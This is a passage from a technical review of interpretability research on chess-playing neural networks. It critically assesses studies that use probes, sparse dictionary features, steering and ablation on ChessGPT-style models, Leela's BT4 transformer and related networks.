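A feature counts toward these metrics only if it matches a concept that the researchers thought to list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling their metrics "sensitive to researcher preconceptions" and noting that the list may leave out important concepts that the model uses.

Player strength is on neither list because it is not a fact about the board, so even a perfect feature for it would add nothing to any score. Yet Karvonen had already shown that the model estimates it. A probe on the 8-layer model could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% on an untrained network. A feature for knights pinned against their queen would add little or nothing to the scores, because the definition of a pin is narrow. Many of the features that Karvonen and colleagues examined track surface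 properties, such as the presence of particular characters. These also add nothing to the scores, though the model presumably needs some of them to write legal notation.

The probe can help explain why a property on the list scores badly. Pins, forks and chances to capture the queen have probe scores below 0.7, so the network may not represent these concepts. It plays at a modest level and may not need them. It could also represent them in a form that a linear probe cannot read, a possibility Karvonen and colleagues leave open.

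"Could give check" is more puzzling, since the probe gets 0.93 and the dictionaries barely beat the untrained network. One explanation is that the network represents only specific checks, such as the queen's on h5 or the bishop's on b5, because predicting the next move requires those and not the general fact. A probe can add up many such signals into a general answer that the network never computes. In that case, the dictionaries should have no feature for it. It is equally possible that the feature exists and the dictionaries missed it, and neither metric can distinguish between these explanations.

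The way dictionaries divide concepts into features also lowers the scores. Bussmann and colleagues distinguish three problems that result from the pressure to use few active features. Feature splitting replaces a general concept with narrow versions of it, as with the four knight features in dictionary B above. Feature absorption leaves a general feature that fails to activate in some cases it should cover. For example, a feature for check might not activate when the queen gives check, because a more specialised feature covers that case. Feature composition merges things that often occur together into one feature, like the pawn on e4 and the knight on f3. Splitting and composition lower coverage much more than board reconstruction, and the piece-on-square scores (0.48 and 0.85) fit this pattern. In language models these problems get worse as dictionaries grow, but the chess dictionaries scored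 better with 8,192 features than with 4,096, so at this scale the extra features still seem to help more than they hurt.

Poor board scores sometimes come from a bad dictionary. When Karvonen applied settings that had worked well after layer 6 to the other layers, the layer 3 dictionary had fewer than 100 features that ever fired, and its board scores were very poor. A reader who saw only those scores could easily have concluded that layer 3 contains no information about the board.

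A high score does not show that the model relies on the feature when it chooses a move. *Interpretability of SAE features representing check* examines this question for 30 features of the same model.

Checking dictionaries against a list of chess facts has become common. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the human-imitating network Maia-2, chose its dictionaries partly by how well their best features detect 93 labelled chess concepts, because low reconstruction error alone does not show that a dictionary has captured any chess. Zhang (2026), in a master's thesis on 6×6 Othello, instead starts from each feature and fits a decision tree to it, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts when the feature will fire. In the first layer's transcoder, 58.1% of features had a tree with an F1 above 0.99. In chess, a feature for a knight and a bishop together would do well on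 such a test, since a tree can check for both pieces. A feature for player strength would still fail, because the tree can only use questions about the board that Zhang wrote by hand.

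## Does a chess language model use the features found in it?

A chess language model uses some of its dictionary features, at least in part, and the best-studied case is check. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg increased the activation of 30 dictionary features for check, and a king move became by far the model's most likely choice even when nothing attacked the king. But these features also stay off during a real check if the plus sign is missing from the game record, and the model then still plays a legal move about 60% of the time. The stronger evidence that such models use an internal representation of the board comes from edits along probe directions, which don't involve a dictionary. A larger study in 2026 made similar edits using dictionary features and found that they had almost no effect.

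### Thirty features for check

In a 2024 forum post, Kutasov and Steinberg describe five days of work at the end of a training course in AI safety research, and they warn that bugs may remain. They used the 8-layer model and one of the dictionaries from Karvonen and colleagues. The dictionary has 4,096 features, of which about 3,900 ever fire. They selected the 30 features that were perfect classifiers, by the earlier metrics, of whether the player to move is in check.

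"Perfect" seems to refer to precision here. In a reply under the post, one of the two explains that many of the features fire only in check but miss many checks. Several respond to a particular kind of attack, such as checks by a knight (feature 3911) or checks from the side by a rook or queen (feature 3168). Features 614 and 2381 both seem to mark a rook or queen attacking the king from above, and their activations are highly correlated. Many of the others have no intuitive description, and almost all have some exceptions.

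A feature also has to fire at the right place in the text to affect a move. Kutasov and Steinberg sorted the characters of 100 games into seven classes, such as the full stop after a move number or the "x" of a capture. Almost half the features in the dictionary had their strong activations mainly in one class. They therefore suspect that many of the 30 features do not affect the prediction at the full stop, the only place where Karvonen and colleagues scored them.

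To test for an effect, they relied on the fact that players move the king far more often when it is in check. A king move starts with "K", so they recorded that character's logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. They set all 30 features to 0.3 times their maximum activation, decoded the result, and corrected for the dictionary's reconstruction error. If $f_i$ is a feature's activation, $m_i$ its maximum and $d_i$ its direction, the edit amounts to

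$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in S} (0.3\,m_i - f_i)\,d_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of 30. The reconstruction error cancels, so nothing else in the vector changes. In positions without check, the logit for "K" rose from about 0 to by far the highest of any character. In positions with check it was already fairly high, and it rose further. The two conclude that the model does use these features to predict the next character.

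That is a reasonable conclusion about the 30 features together, though the edit is crude. At most two pieces can give check at once, so a vector that signals checks from a knight, from above, from the side and along a diagonal does not correspond to any position in a real game. The edit also raised the model's scores for characters that cannot legally follow a full stop, probably because some of the features belong to other parts of the notation. The post does not compare the result with an edit to 30 unrelated features or count how many of the king moves were legal. Its only ablation result is a remark, without figures, that reducing the activations significantly lowers the logit for "K".

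The choice of control can matter a lot in such a test. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment on a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that predicts values for moves. A probe found a direction for pieces pinned to their king, and changing the activations along it altered the predicted values. A direction for a broader concept, a king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect at the same strength, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The recommended move rarely changed. In the check study, a comparable control would be a set of features for something close to check, such as an exposed king.

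### A check without its plus sign

The plus sign in "Nd4+" is redundant, since the position determines whether the move gives check. Kutasov and Steinberg first cut off game records just before a plus sign. The model predicted the sign about 97% of the time, so it can infer from the moves that a check has occurred. They then deleted the sign and continued the record to the next full stop, so that it ended "Nd4 26." instead of "Nd4+ 26."

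The 30 features almost never fired. This largely settles a doubt about their near-perfect scores, since it shows that the features depend on the plus sign at the full stop and that the position of the pieces is not enough to activate them. The knight feature might combine the sign with the letter "N" a few characters earlier, but the features for the direction of an attack must use more than the sign and a letter.

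The share of legal moves fell from about 100% to 60%. Kutasov and Steinberg had expected a larger fall if the model were ignoring the check, because most moves that would otherwise be legal leave the king under attack. They infer that the model keeps some information about the check outside these features. This may be right, but some natural moves happen to answer a check. After "Bxc3+", for example, a player would usually recapture the bishop whether or not it gave check. A fair baseline would be how often the model would play a legal move if it ignored the check, which the post does not estimate.

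The altered record is also misleading, because checks in the training games normally carry the sign and its absence is therefore strong evidence that there is no check. A model that plays an illegal move here may be giving the notation more weight than its own representation of the board.

### Editing the board and the player's skill

Karvonen's piece-erasing edits, described earlier, also worked on the 8-layer model, which has the check features. Applying them at four successive layers raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the erased piece from 41.0% to 90.4%.

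On the original board, 81.8% of the edited model's moves were legal. The two rates are close because most moves are legal with or without the missing piece. The exceptions include moves onto the square that the erased piece still occupies on the real board. Karvonen also searched at each move for an edit strength that produced a legal move, and found one about 98% of the time. That is an upper bound, because the search used the outcome to choose the strength.

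To edit playing skill, he used a different kind of vector, the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players minus the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this vector at every character should make the model predict the moves of a stronger player. He kept the edits small enough for over 98% of moves to stay legal, and had each version of the model play 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish. The table gives win rates in per cent, with a draw counted as half a win.

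| Model and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The gains are more convincing than the losses because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. A disturbance unrelated to skill is unlikely to raise the win rate 2.6 times, as the intervention did for the larger model after random moves. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the play of weak players, so the model continues in the same style. His skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. A vector taken from the probe also helped after random moves, though less, with win rates of 24.7% and 42.2%.

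### Board edits built from dictionary features

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compared probe edits with dictionary edits directly. They trained a 12-layer model on 94 million Lichess games, written as pairs of squares ("e2e4"), and a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features for every layer. Like Karvonen, they erased the piece that the model was about to move. Their score is the total probability that the model gives to legal continuations,

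$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v ,$$

where $y_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $G_B$ is the set of tokens that can form part of a legal move on board $B$. With no edit, the score on the board without the piece was already 41.0%. The model puts about 60% of its probability on its favourite move on average, and the rest goes largely to moves of other pieces.

Subtracting a plain probe's direction raised the score to 88.8%. A random vector of the same length left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the effect. In one example, after 1.e4 d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues edited the activations so that Black's pawns appeared to be on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which leaves White's e-pawn without a legal move. The model then gave a 76% probability to moving the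 d-pawn and almost none to moving the e-pawn.

The dictionary versions scored only slightly above 41.0%. The article's summary describes this as a 41% success rate, but the model scores nearly the same without any intervention. With over 400,000 samples, the improvement was statistically significant, though Davis and colleagues consider it too small to be useful.

They built these edits in two ways. One trains a probe on the feature activations and uses the decoder to translate its weights back into a direction in the residual stream. The other takes the average feature activations in positions where a piece stands on a square, and subtracts the average where it does not. Because the decoder is linear, decoding this second difference gives

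$$W_d\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid T] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid F]\big) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \mid T] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \mid F],$$

with $T$ the positions that have the piece and $F$ those that lack it. A dictionary that reconstructs well would therefore produce nearly the same vector as a plain difference of average activations, the kind of vector that worked for Karvonen's skill edits. Davis and colleagues did not try the plain difference, so it is hard to tell whether the dictionary or the averaging is at fault. Averages also bring in whatever tends to accompany a piece, such as the stage of the game.

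Their explanation is that a dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations breaks them into fragments that don't correspond to pieces and squares. Another possibility is that these particular dictionaries were poor. Probes trained on their features mostly predicted the board less accurately than a probe on the model's raw token and position embeddings, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' best dictionaries recovered most of the board. Because each edit combined many features, the result doesn't show whether any single feature affects a move. *Playing Dumb* does steer with dictionary features, but in Maia-2, a network that imitates human players.

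### The layer matters

A probe or feature can be accurate at a layer where changing it no longer makes much difference. In the January 2026 preprint version of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, probes recovered the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best from layer 3 to layer 7. The preprint attributes this to early edits coming before the model has computed the board, and late edits coming after later computations have already used it. Karvonen's single-layer edits follow the same pattern, with 85.5% legal moves at the fifth of eight layers and only 42.5% at the last, hardly better than no edit.

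This helps explain a result that seems to contradict Karvonen's. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and concluded that in most of them, the board state that a probe reads has no causal role in the next prediction. They had an opponent choose legal moves meant to provoke an illegal reply. Against a model trained on Karvonen's Lichess games, starting after 20 random moves, an opponent that directly sought illegal replies got one in 66.7% of games. An opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe got one in 8.0% of games, less than the 24.4% for an opponent that played at random.

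Balogh and Jelasity also computed the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect the probe's error, and the corresponding direction for the model's prediction error. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every model. But the probes were at the last layer, where the model has only the next token left to predict. Board information there may be left over from earlier layers, so the finding is compatible with Karvonen's successful edits in the middle of the network.

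The check features come from layer 6 of 8, so ablating them there could miss some of their influence in earlier layers. A step-by-step account of how the model computes the board would help researchers choose where to intervene. Mei's 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, proposes an algorithm for this computation in a GPT-2-style model trained on game records.

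### Moves without a value

All the tests on game-record models measure the effect on moves, because these models have no value head. Even the skill vector affects a model's win rate only by changing its moves. Such a model may well contain an estimate of who is winning, since human players trade pieces or take risks depending on whether they are ahead. Researchers would first have to locate that estimate, perhaps with a probe trained on engine evaluations and compared with simpler predictors such as material. Editing the estimate would then show up only indirectly, for example as more frequent queen exchanges, which is much harder to score than whether a move is legal.

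## What do dictionary features show about how Leela's transformer chooses a move?

Lin and colleagues found that changing one feature on one square can make Leela's transformer much more or much less likely to play a move, sometimes in the direction a chess player would expect from the feature's label. This is better causal evidence about dictionary features than anything from the game-record models. Their full account of how the network reaches a decision is less well supported. It comes mostly from one position, a mate in one that the network fails to rank first, and the intermediate steps they identify account for only a small part of the change they set out to explain.

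The network, BT4, has 15 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. On sets of Lichess puzzles, its policy alone found 99.6% of the mates in one, 97.0% of the mates in two and 70.7% of the mates in five. It also won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. BT4 takes the board as input, with one token per square, so every activation belongs to a square and a feature cannot detect check by copying the plus sign that marks it in written moves.

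### A sparse substitute for every layer

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 15 feed-forward layers and a Lorsa module for each of the 15 attention layers. Each has 16,384 features, with 30 active on each square, for a total of 491,520 features and up to 57,600 activations per position. They trained them on 800 million squares from rated Lichess games, equivalent to 12.5 million boards.

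The Lorsa modules started training with the original layer's query and key matrices and with the weights of Smolgen, a component that computes extra attention scores from a compressed description of the whole board. This makes it more likely that a Lorsa feature on h7 draws on the same squares as the real attention layer, though training could still change which squares it draws on.

Every substitute has an explained variance above 0.6 and an error ratio below 0.3. The error ratio is the average length of the error vector divided by the average length of the true output. Attention layers in the middle of the network have the lowest explained variance. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the more complex exchange of information between squares at that depth.

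The error ratio makes the fit look better than it is because it includes the average output, which is the same for every input and easy to reproduce. Explained variance leaves this constant part out, and by that measure the weakest substitutes may miss up to 40% of the output's variance. For a layer exactly at both limits, the squared error is about 0.3² = 0.09 of the output's squared length and also 40% of the variance. The variance is then roughly 0.09 / 0.4, or 22.5%, of the squared length, and the average output accounts for the other 77.5%.

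These figures describe each layer separately. Lin and colleagues do not report how BT4 plays when all 30 substitutes replace the originals at once, which could let errors build up from layer to layer. Their interventions avoid this problem because they change the residual stream of the original network and use its own layers for the rest of the computation. But an explanation made of the dictionaries' features will still leave out anything the dictionaries miss.

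### What the features respond to

To label a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active and wrote a rule that a program could check. They counted a feature as active on a square if it exceeded 10% of its maximum. Precision and recall are calculated over squares rather than positions.

| What the rule checks about the square | Kind and layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
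| An enemy knight stands here | Transcoder, 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One's own pawn stands here | Transcoder, 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One's own pawn can capture a piece here | Transcoder, 6 | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| One's own bishop can reach it | Lorsa, 8 | 98.7 | 85.8 |
| One's own knight can reach it | Lorsa, 5 | 100 | 61.3 |
| An enemy rook defends it along the rank | Lorsa, 0 | 99.3 | 23.8 |
| It has the same colour as one's own king's square | Lorsa, 7 | 100 | 8.6 |
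| One's own queen or rook could give check here | Transcoder, 13 | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| The enemy queen threatens mate here | Transcoder, 1 | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| The policy's favourite move ends here | Transcoder, 14 | 99.2 | 78.7 |
| The policy's favourite move starts here | Transcoder, 14 | 88.0 | 1.7 |

Some layer 0 features detect knights and pawns perfectly, which is expected because the input for each square includes the piece on it. The Lorsa features for movement are more interesting because one can trace each activation to the squares that contribute to it. For example, the bishop feature in layer 8 is active on the squares the bishop can reach, and the contribution comes from the square where the bishop stands. By the last layer, there are features for the start and end of the move the policy favours, and two that track the predicted value.

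Most of the tactical features have lower precision, between 64% and 84%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to weak activations on irrelevant squares, which a yes-or-no test counts as full errors. Some of the rules are also looser than the labels. For example, the layer-13 feature in the table is labeled "checkmate target", but its rule only tests whether the queen or rook could give check on the square. Every mate is a check, so the precision for actual mates can't be higher than 64.5% and may be much lower.

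The three chess players mentioned earlier, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored Lorsa features an average of 3.73 out of 5 for consistent activations, compared with 4.15 for transcoder features and 2.05 for ordinary neurons. They also judged both kinds of feature more complex than the neurons (2.25 and 2.54 against 1.45), so simplicity does not explain the features' higher consistency scores. To keep the comparison blind, the players did not see the squares that Lorsa features draw on, which probably lowered those features' scores. In a language model, He and colleagues found Lorsa heads about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In automated ratings, Lorsa scored higher in six of 24 comparisons, the SAE scored higher in three, and 15 were ties.

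It is unknown how many of BT4's features a chess player could interpret. Lin and colleagues list 21 of nearly half a million, chosen as examples of interpretable features. They acknowledge that others remain obscure, including dense features, which are active on a large share of inputs. Monroe and colleagues sampled their cross-layer transcoder for Maia-3 more fairly by annotating the first 20 features of each layer, which is close to a random draw because the order of features is arbitrary. They report that interpretable features were common. Some features made little sense from the most activating positions alone but became clear once the active squares were marked. Maia-3 has a similar architecture, so BT4 may also have many interpretable features, but testing this would require the same kind of sample from BT4's own dictionaries.

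### Precise features that miss most cases

The feature for squares of the king's colour activates only on those squares (perfect precision), but on just 8.6% of them (recall). Lin and colleagues suggest that this feature and others like it are fragments of a broader concept. It would take about twelve features of this size, with no overlap, to cover all squares of the king's colour. For the start of the favourite move, where the feature's recall is 1.7%, it would take almost 60.

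Feature splitting and feature absorption, which also lowered the scores of the chess language model's dictionaries, can both produce such fragments. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of splitting in a language model, where one feature represents words that start with a small "l" and another represents words that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and together they represent what a single feature could. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature looks right in most cases.

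Checks and mates show how this comes about, since every mate is also a check. Suppose that a network writes a direction $c$ on any square where the queen could give check, and adds a second direction $m$ if the check would be mate. The faithful dictionary has one feature for $c$ and one for $m$, and a mating square needs both:

$$x = c + m.$$

A dictionary can use one fewer feature by storing the sum $c + m$ of the check and mate directions as a single direction and leaving the check feature off whenever mate is possible. The reconstruction is just as good, and with a limit of 30 features per square, the dictionary can use the freed feature for something else. The check feature then represents "check but not mate", although its most active squares would look to a player like checks in general.

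Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption in a toy dictionary with four known features. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a special case of it in 5%. The trained dictionary's feature for the general concept did not activate on the special case but was otherwise correct, so it had perfect precision and a recall of 20/25, or 80%. Four such special cases that never coincide would reduce recall to 20%. The team then found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested. Dictionaries with few active features tended towards high precision and low recall, as in much of the BT4 table.

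Splitting and absorption are likely explanations for the low recall in chess, but Lin and colleagues have not shown that either occurs in a given feature. A label that is too broad would also lower recall. If the feature labeled as the enemy queen's mate threats responds only to one particular attacking formation, its recall for all mate threats will be low even if no related features cover the rest. One could check by collecting the squares that a feature misses and looking for other features that are active there. For absorption, the directions of those features should also contain the direction of the feature that stayed off. Chanin and colleagues ran a similar test on the word "short", where a feature for words beginning with "S" stayed off. A feature for the word itself had a large effect on the model's spelling of the first letter, and the effect vanished when they removed the "starts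 with S" direction from that feature's direction.

Absorption also matters for explaining moves. If a check feature is off on a mating square, ablating it there does nothing, and one could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the fact that the move is check.

### How to build a reasoning pathway

Lin and colleagues call their explanation of a move a "reasoning pathway". It is a graph in which each node is a feature on a particular square and each arrow is an effect of one feature on a later one. The construction goes like this:

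1. Pick a position and a move $m$, preferably one with a probability above 25%, because effects on unlikely moves are noisy. Run BT4 and list the active features.
2. Ablate one of these features, let the rest of the network run, and record how the probability of the move changes:
$$\text{Eff}(f, m) = P_{\text{ablated}}(m) - P(m).$$
Restore the feature and go on to the next.
3. Keep the features with the largest influence on the move. For the main case study the number is 200.
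4. Among those, ablate each earlier feature $f_i$ again and record the relative change in the activation $a_j$ of each later feature:
$$\text{Eff}(f_i, f_j) = \frac{a_j^{\text{ablated}} - a_j}{a_j}.$$
5. Draw an arrow where the effect exceeds 10% of the later feature's activation.
6. Group features with related meanings so that a person can read the graph.

Suppose a bishop feature on h7 is active in layer 1 and the move has a probability of 30%. If ablating the feature lowers that probability to 24%, the feature's effect is −6 percentage points. If the ablation also lowers a later attack feature's activation from 2.0 to 1.5, the relative change is −25%, and an arrow joins the two features.

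The method ablates features one at a time, so if two features both represent the bishop's control of h7 and either is enough on its own, the graph may omit both. Later layers can also compensate for a missing feature, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Lin and colleagues checked whether ablation is a representative intervention by varying the steering factor from −2 to 2 for ten features in each of 100 positions. The effect on the favourite move was nearly linear, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. This supports using ablation to study single features with small effects, although almost any smooth response looks linear over a short range. The test does not show what happens when several features change together.

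### A queen mate that comes second

In the main case study, White can checkmate with Qxh7. The bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's rook on f7 can't capture her because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%. It ranks fxg7+, a pawn capture with check, first at 35.8%, and gives another queen capture, Qxd7, 26.1%. BT4 rarely misses a mate in one, so this position is useful for studying a fault but isn't representative of how the network usually chooses moves.

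Lin and colleagues began with the bishop. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and take information from d3. Cutting the attention from h7 to d3 in all three sharply reduced their activations, but the probability of the mate fell only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Steering the three features with a factor of −2 reduced the probability to 0.7%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to BT4 holding the same information in several layers. The three features write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97 compared with 0.17 for a random baseline. If there are further copies in those directions, strong steering would cancel them too. This is plausible, but a factor of −2 reverses each feature, and no real position contains a negative amount of bishop control. Cutting the attention lowers the log odds of the mate by 0.28, while steering lowers them by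 4.05, more than 14 times as much. If cutting the attention is close to an ordinary ablation, a linear effect would only have doubled. Hidden copies may account for the excess, or steering may have put the network in a state that it never meets in play. Ablating all features with a similar direction at normal strength would help to decide between these explanations, as would reversing three unrelated features on h7, but Lin and colleagues report neither test.

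The rook experiment is more convincing. A Lorsa feature in the first layer responds to squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. It is active on g7, where the rook protects the knight, and inactive on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7 without changing the board. If the feature represents defense by a rook, the model should now treat h7 as defended and be less likely to play the mating queen capture there. The probability of that move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

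Several later features changed in ways consistent with the chess prediction. Four features on h7 switched off completely, including one for a knight that blocks a rook's protection and one for queen checks with support along a diagonal. The layer-13 "checkmate target" feature fell by only 31.5%, so the network still represented much of the attack. The copied activation has a size that occurs in the same position, unlike those of the reversed bishop features, and the chess prediction was specific enough that the results could have contradicted it.

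It is unclear whether the rook feature responds to any defended square or only to a defended knight, because the printed rule for it mentions an enemy knight. If it responds only to defended knights, its inactivity on h7 would not mean that the pawn there is undefended. The experiment also lacks a control in which an unrelated feature of the same size is added on h7. Adding any unrelated signal to that key square in the first layer might well disturb the attack.

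### The pawn on g2

The largest effect in the study comes from a pawn that takes no part in the mate. When Lin and colleagues ablated the own-pawn feature on g2, the probability of Qxh7+ rose from 28.8% to 90.6%. They also removed the pawn from the board and got nearly the same result:

| Move | Original | Pawn feature ablated | Pawn removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
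| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The close match is strong evidence that this feature accounts for most of the pawn's influence on the choice of move. Davis and colleagues had almost no success erasing pieces with dictionary features in a model trained on game records. In Leela's transformer a single feature is enough, perhaps because it sits in the first layer, before the network has spread the information to other squares.

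According to Lin and colleagues, the pawn counts against the mate because the network gives too much weight to defence, a fault they call "defensive fixation". In their account, White's position seems secure with the pawn in place, and the policy favours cautious moves. They name two intermediate steps.

One step concerns the queen on h3, which the g2 pawn protects. Ablating the pawn feature lowers a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%. That feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected (correlation 0.52), so the drop may signal that the queen is exposed and should move. In the other step, a feature for threatened checks from an enemy rook or queen moves from g2 to g7 when the pawn feature is ablated, which should count against moving the f6 pawn.

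Direct tests of both steps gave small effects. Steering the queen-exchange feature with a factor of −2 raised the probability of Qxh7+ by 3.62 percentage points and that of Qxd7 by 2.03. Copying the threat feature from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ from 35.8% to 32.6%. In log odds, the first step reproduces about 5% of the rise in the mate and the second about 4% of the fall in fxg7+. The increase in Qxd7 is also in the wrong direction, since ablating the pawn feature nearly eliminates that move. The two features may contribute, but most of the pawn feature's effect on the move remains unexplained.

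Ablating the pawn feature raises the raw score of Qxh7+ from 2.04 to 3.53 and lowers those of its two rivals from 2.26 to −0.79 and from 1.95 to −2.24. The first change alone would have brought the probability of the mate to about 64%, and the fall of the two rivals alone would have brought it to about 70%. A large part of the jump therefore comes from the other moves getting worse, which can be explained without appealing to excessive caution. If the black rook recaptures on g7 when White has no pawn on g2, it may face White's king down an open file.

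In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found independent evidence that Leela tends toward cautious moves. They studied T82, a Leela network of the same depth but with 768 dimensions, and used no dictionary. To read a move from an intermediate layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and ran the policy head. In thousands of puzzles, some intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. The right moves in these "forgotten" puzzles were mostly forcing, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaced the right move with a quiet one.

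Sandmann and colleagues then steered layer 13 so that the policy put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, as measured by an older version of Stockfish. This recovered 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles, while steering in random directions recovered far fewer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same setting gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The preference for safety therefore causes T82 to miss tactics in many positions. The training objective does not seem to be the cause, because the search that supplies the policy's training target would have put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. The value head, applied to the position after each move, also rated the right move above the one played in 97.0% of cases, so the problem is in the policy.

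None of this confirms the particular mechanism in BT4. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in all six Leela networks they examined, but those networks were all narrower than BT4. In T82, the right move usually stayed in first place until the final feed-forward layer, far from a pawn detector in layer 0. BT4 now has a transcoder for that last layer, and the features that activate there when a mate loses first place would be natural candidates to ablate next.

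### Do rival moves use different features?

In a test that does not depend on the queen mate, Lin and colleagues built pathways for the top two moves in many positions and kept the 100 most influential features of each. They measured overlap as the number of features the two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one set. The last column below gives the average overlap as a rough count of shared features.

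| Positions | Overlap | Shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (top move leads by at least 80 points) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Undecided (top move leads by at most 20 points) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

Two rival moves share far more features than expected by chance, but most of their influential features differ. Features also affect later features in their own pathway more strongly than those in the rival pathway. In confident positions, ablating an earlier feature changed later ones in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, and later ones in the rival pathway by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 processes candidate moves in parallel.

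Some of this separation follows from the design of the network. Because the policy head uses only a move's start and end squares, two moves between different squares will depend on different places on the board. Overlap is highest when the moves share a starting square. The low overlap in confident positions may also be partly noise. If the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%, and Lin and colleagues avoid such unlikely moves when they draw pathways. The top 100 features for a move with a probability of 1% could be a rather arbitrary set, which would lower the overlap.

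The policy head also helps to explain where the influential features are. To measure this, Lin and colleagues added up the absolute effects of all features on each square $s$ to get a total $W_s$, and computed the share that belongs to the move's own two squares:

$$\text{MCR} = \frac{W_{\text{start}} + W_{\text{end}}}{\sum_s W_s}.$$

Across 1,000 random positions, this share rises through the layers and comes close to 1 in the last. It has to be high at the end, where only those two squares still count, but the gradual rise before that shows that information relevant to the move starts out spread over the board and collects on the two squares over many layers.

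### Four more positions

The study's appendix gives four more pathways, all for moves that BT4 gets right, so the method produces readable graphs for more than the one failure. In the first, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and a knight moves to defend. One Lorsa feature in layer 13 marks h7 as a square that the knight can defend, and another in layer 14 carries this information to the square where the knight lands. In the second, the queen check Qc4+ both attacks the opposing king and prevents a mate in one by the enemy queen. Its pathway contains features for the enemy's mate threat as well as for the diagonal attack. The third is for a knight sacrifice on g6 that forces mate with the rook, and it is relevant to whether the network looks ahead.

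These graphs add more to the range of examples than to the causal evidence. The ablations used to build a pathway show that its features affect the move, but Lin and colleagues report no further test of whether the labels are right, like the one with the copied rook feature. They also knew which move was good and why when they wrote the interpretations. With 200 influential features to choose from, a strong player could probably find some that match almost any sensible explanation.

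The fourth position is the hardest. Only Ne5, a sacrifice, keeps White's advantage, and the study's strongest player might well have chosen the natural developing move Bg2 instead. BT4 ranks Ne5 first, at 42.7%. Its pathway includes features for the d-file opening for White's rook, a later queen attack on f7, and the enemy bishop losing its target. No feature in the pathway explicitly represents how the knights work together on c3, which Lin and colleagues consider one of the ideas in the position. The network may not use that idea, or it may represent it in the part of the computation that the dictionaries fail to reconstruct.

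## Do dictionary features represent plans?

No study has yet shown that sparse dictionary features represent a chess network's plans. The good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some hard positions comes from patching, attention ablations and probes, not from dictionary features. Two projects searched directly for planning concepts, but both found them in activations computed when the network was given positions from later in a line of play. These activations cannot show what the network anticipates before the first move.

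A plan feature is one whose activation depends on positions that would arise from the moves the network rates most likely. A threat feature depends only on what the pieces can do now. In a puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives mate on h4. The rook move cannot already be mate, because White would then have a second winning move. A feature active on h4 is a plan feature if it is active because the rook will give mate there after the capture, but not if it is active only because the rook can move there.

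By this definition, most of the tactical features that dictionaries have found are threat features. Many of the Maia-3 features that Monroe and colleagues describe, for example, correspond to forks and pins and are strongest on the squares involved in the tactic. The positions that activate a feature most strongly often don't show whether it represents a threat or a plan, since players usually plan to carry out their threats. A more informative test would keep the threat and change the expected continuation, for instance by giving Black a second reply to the knight sacrifice. A feature for the rook's reach should stay the same, while a plan feature should weaken.

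### Concepts from search lines in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that motivate a whole sequence of moves. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that optimises for one or more concepts.

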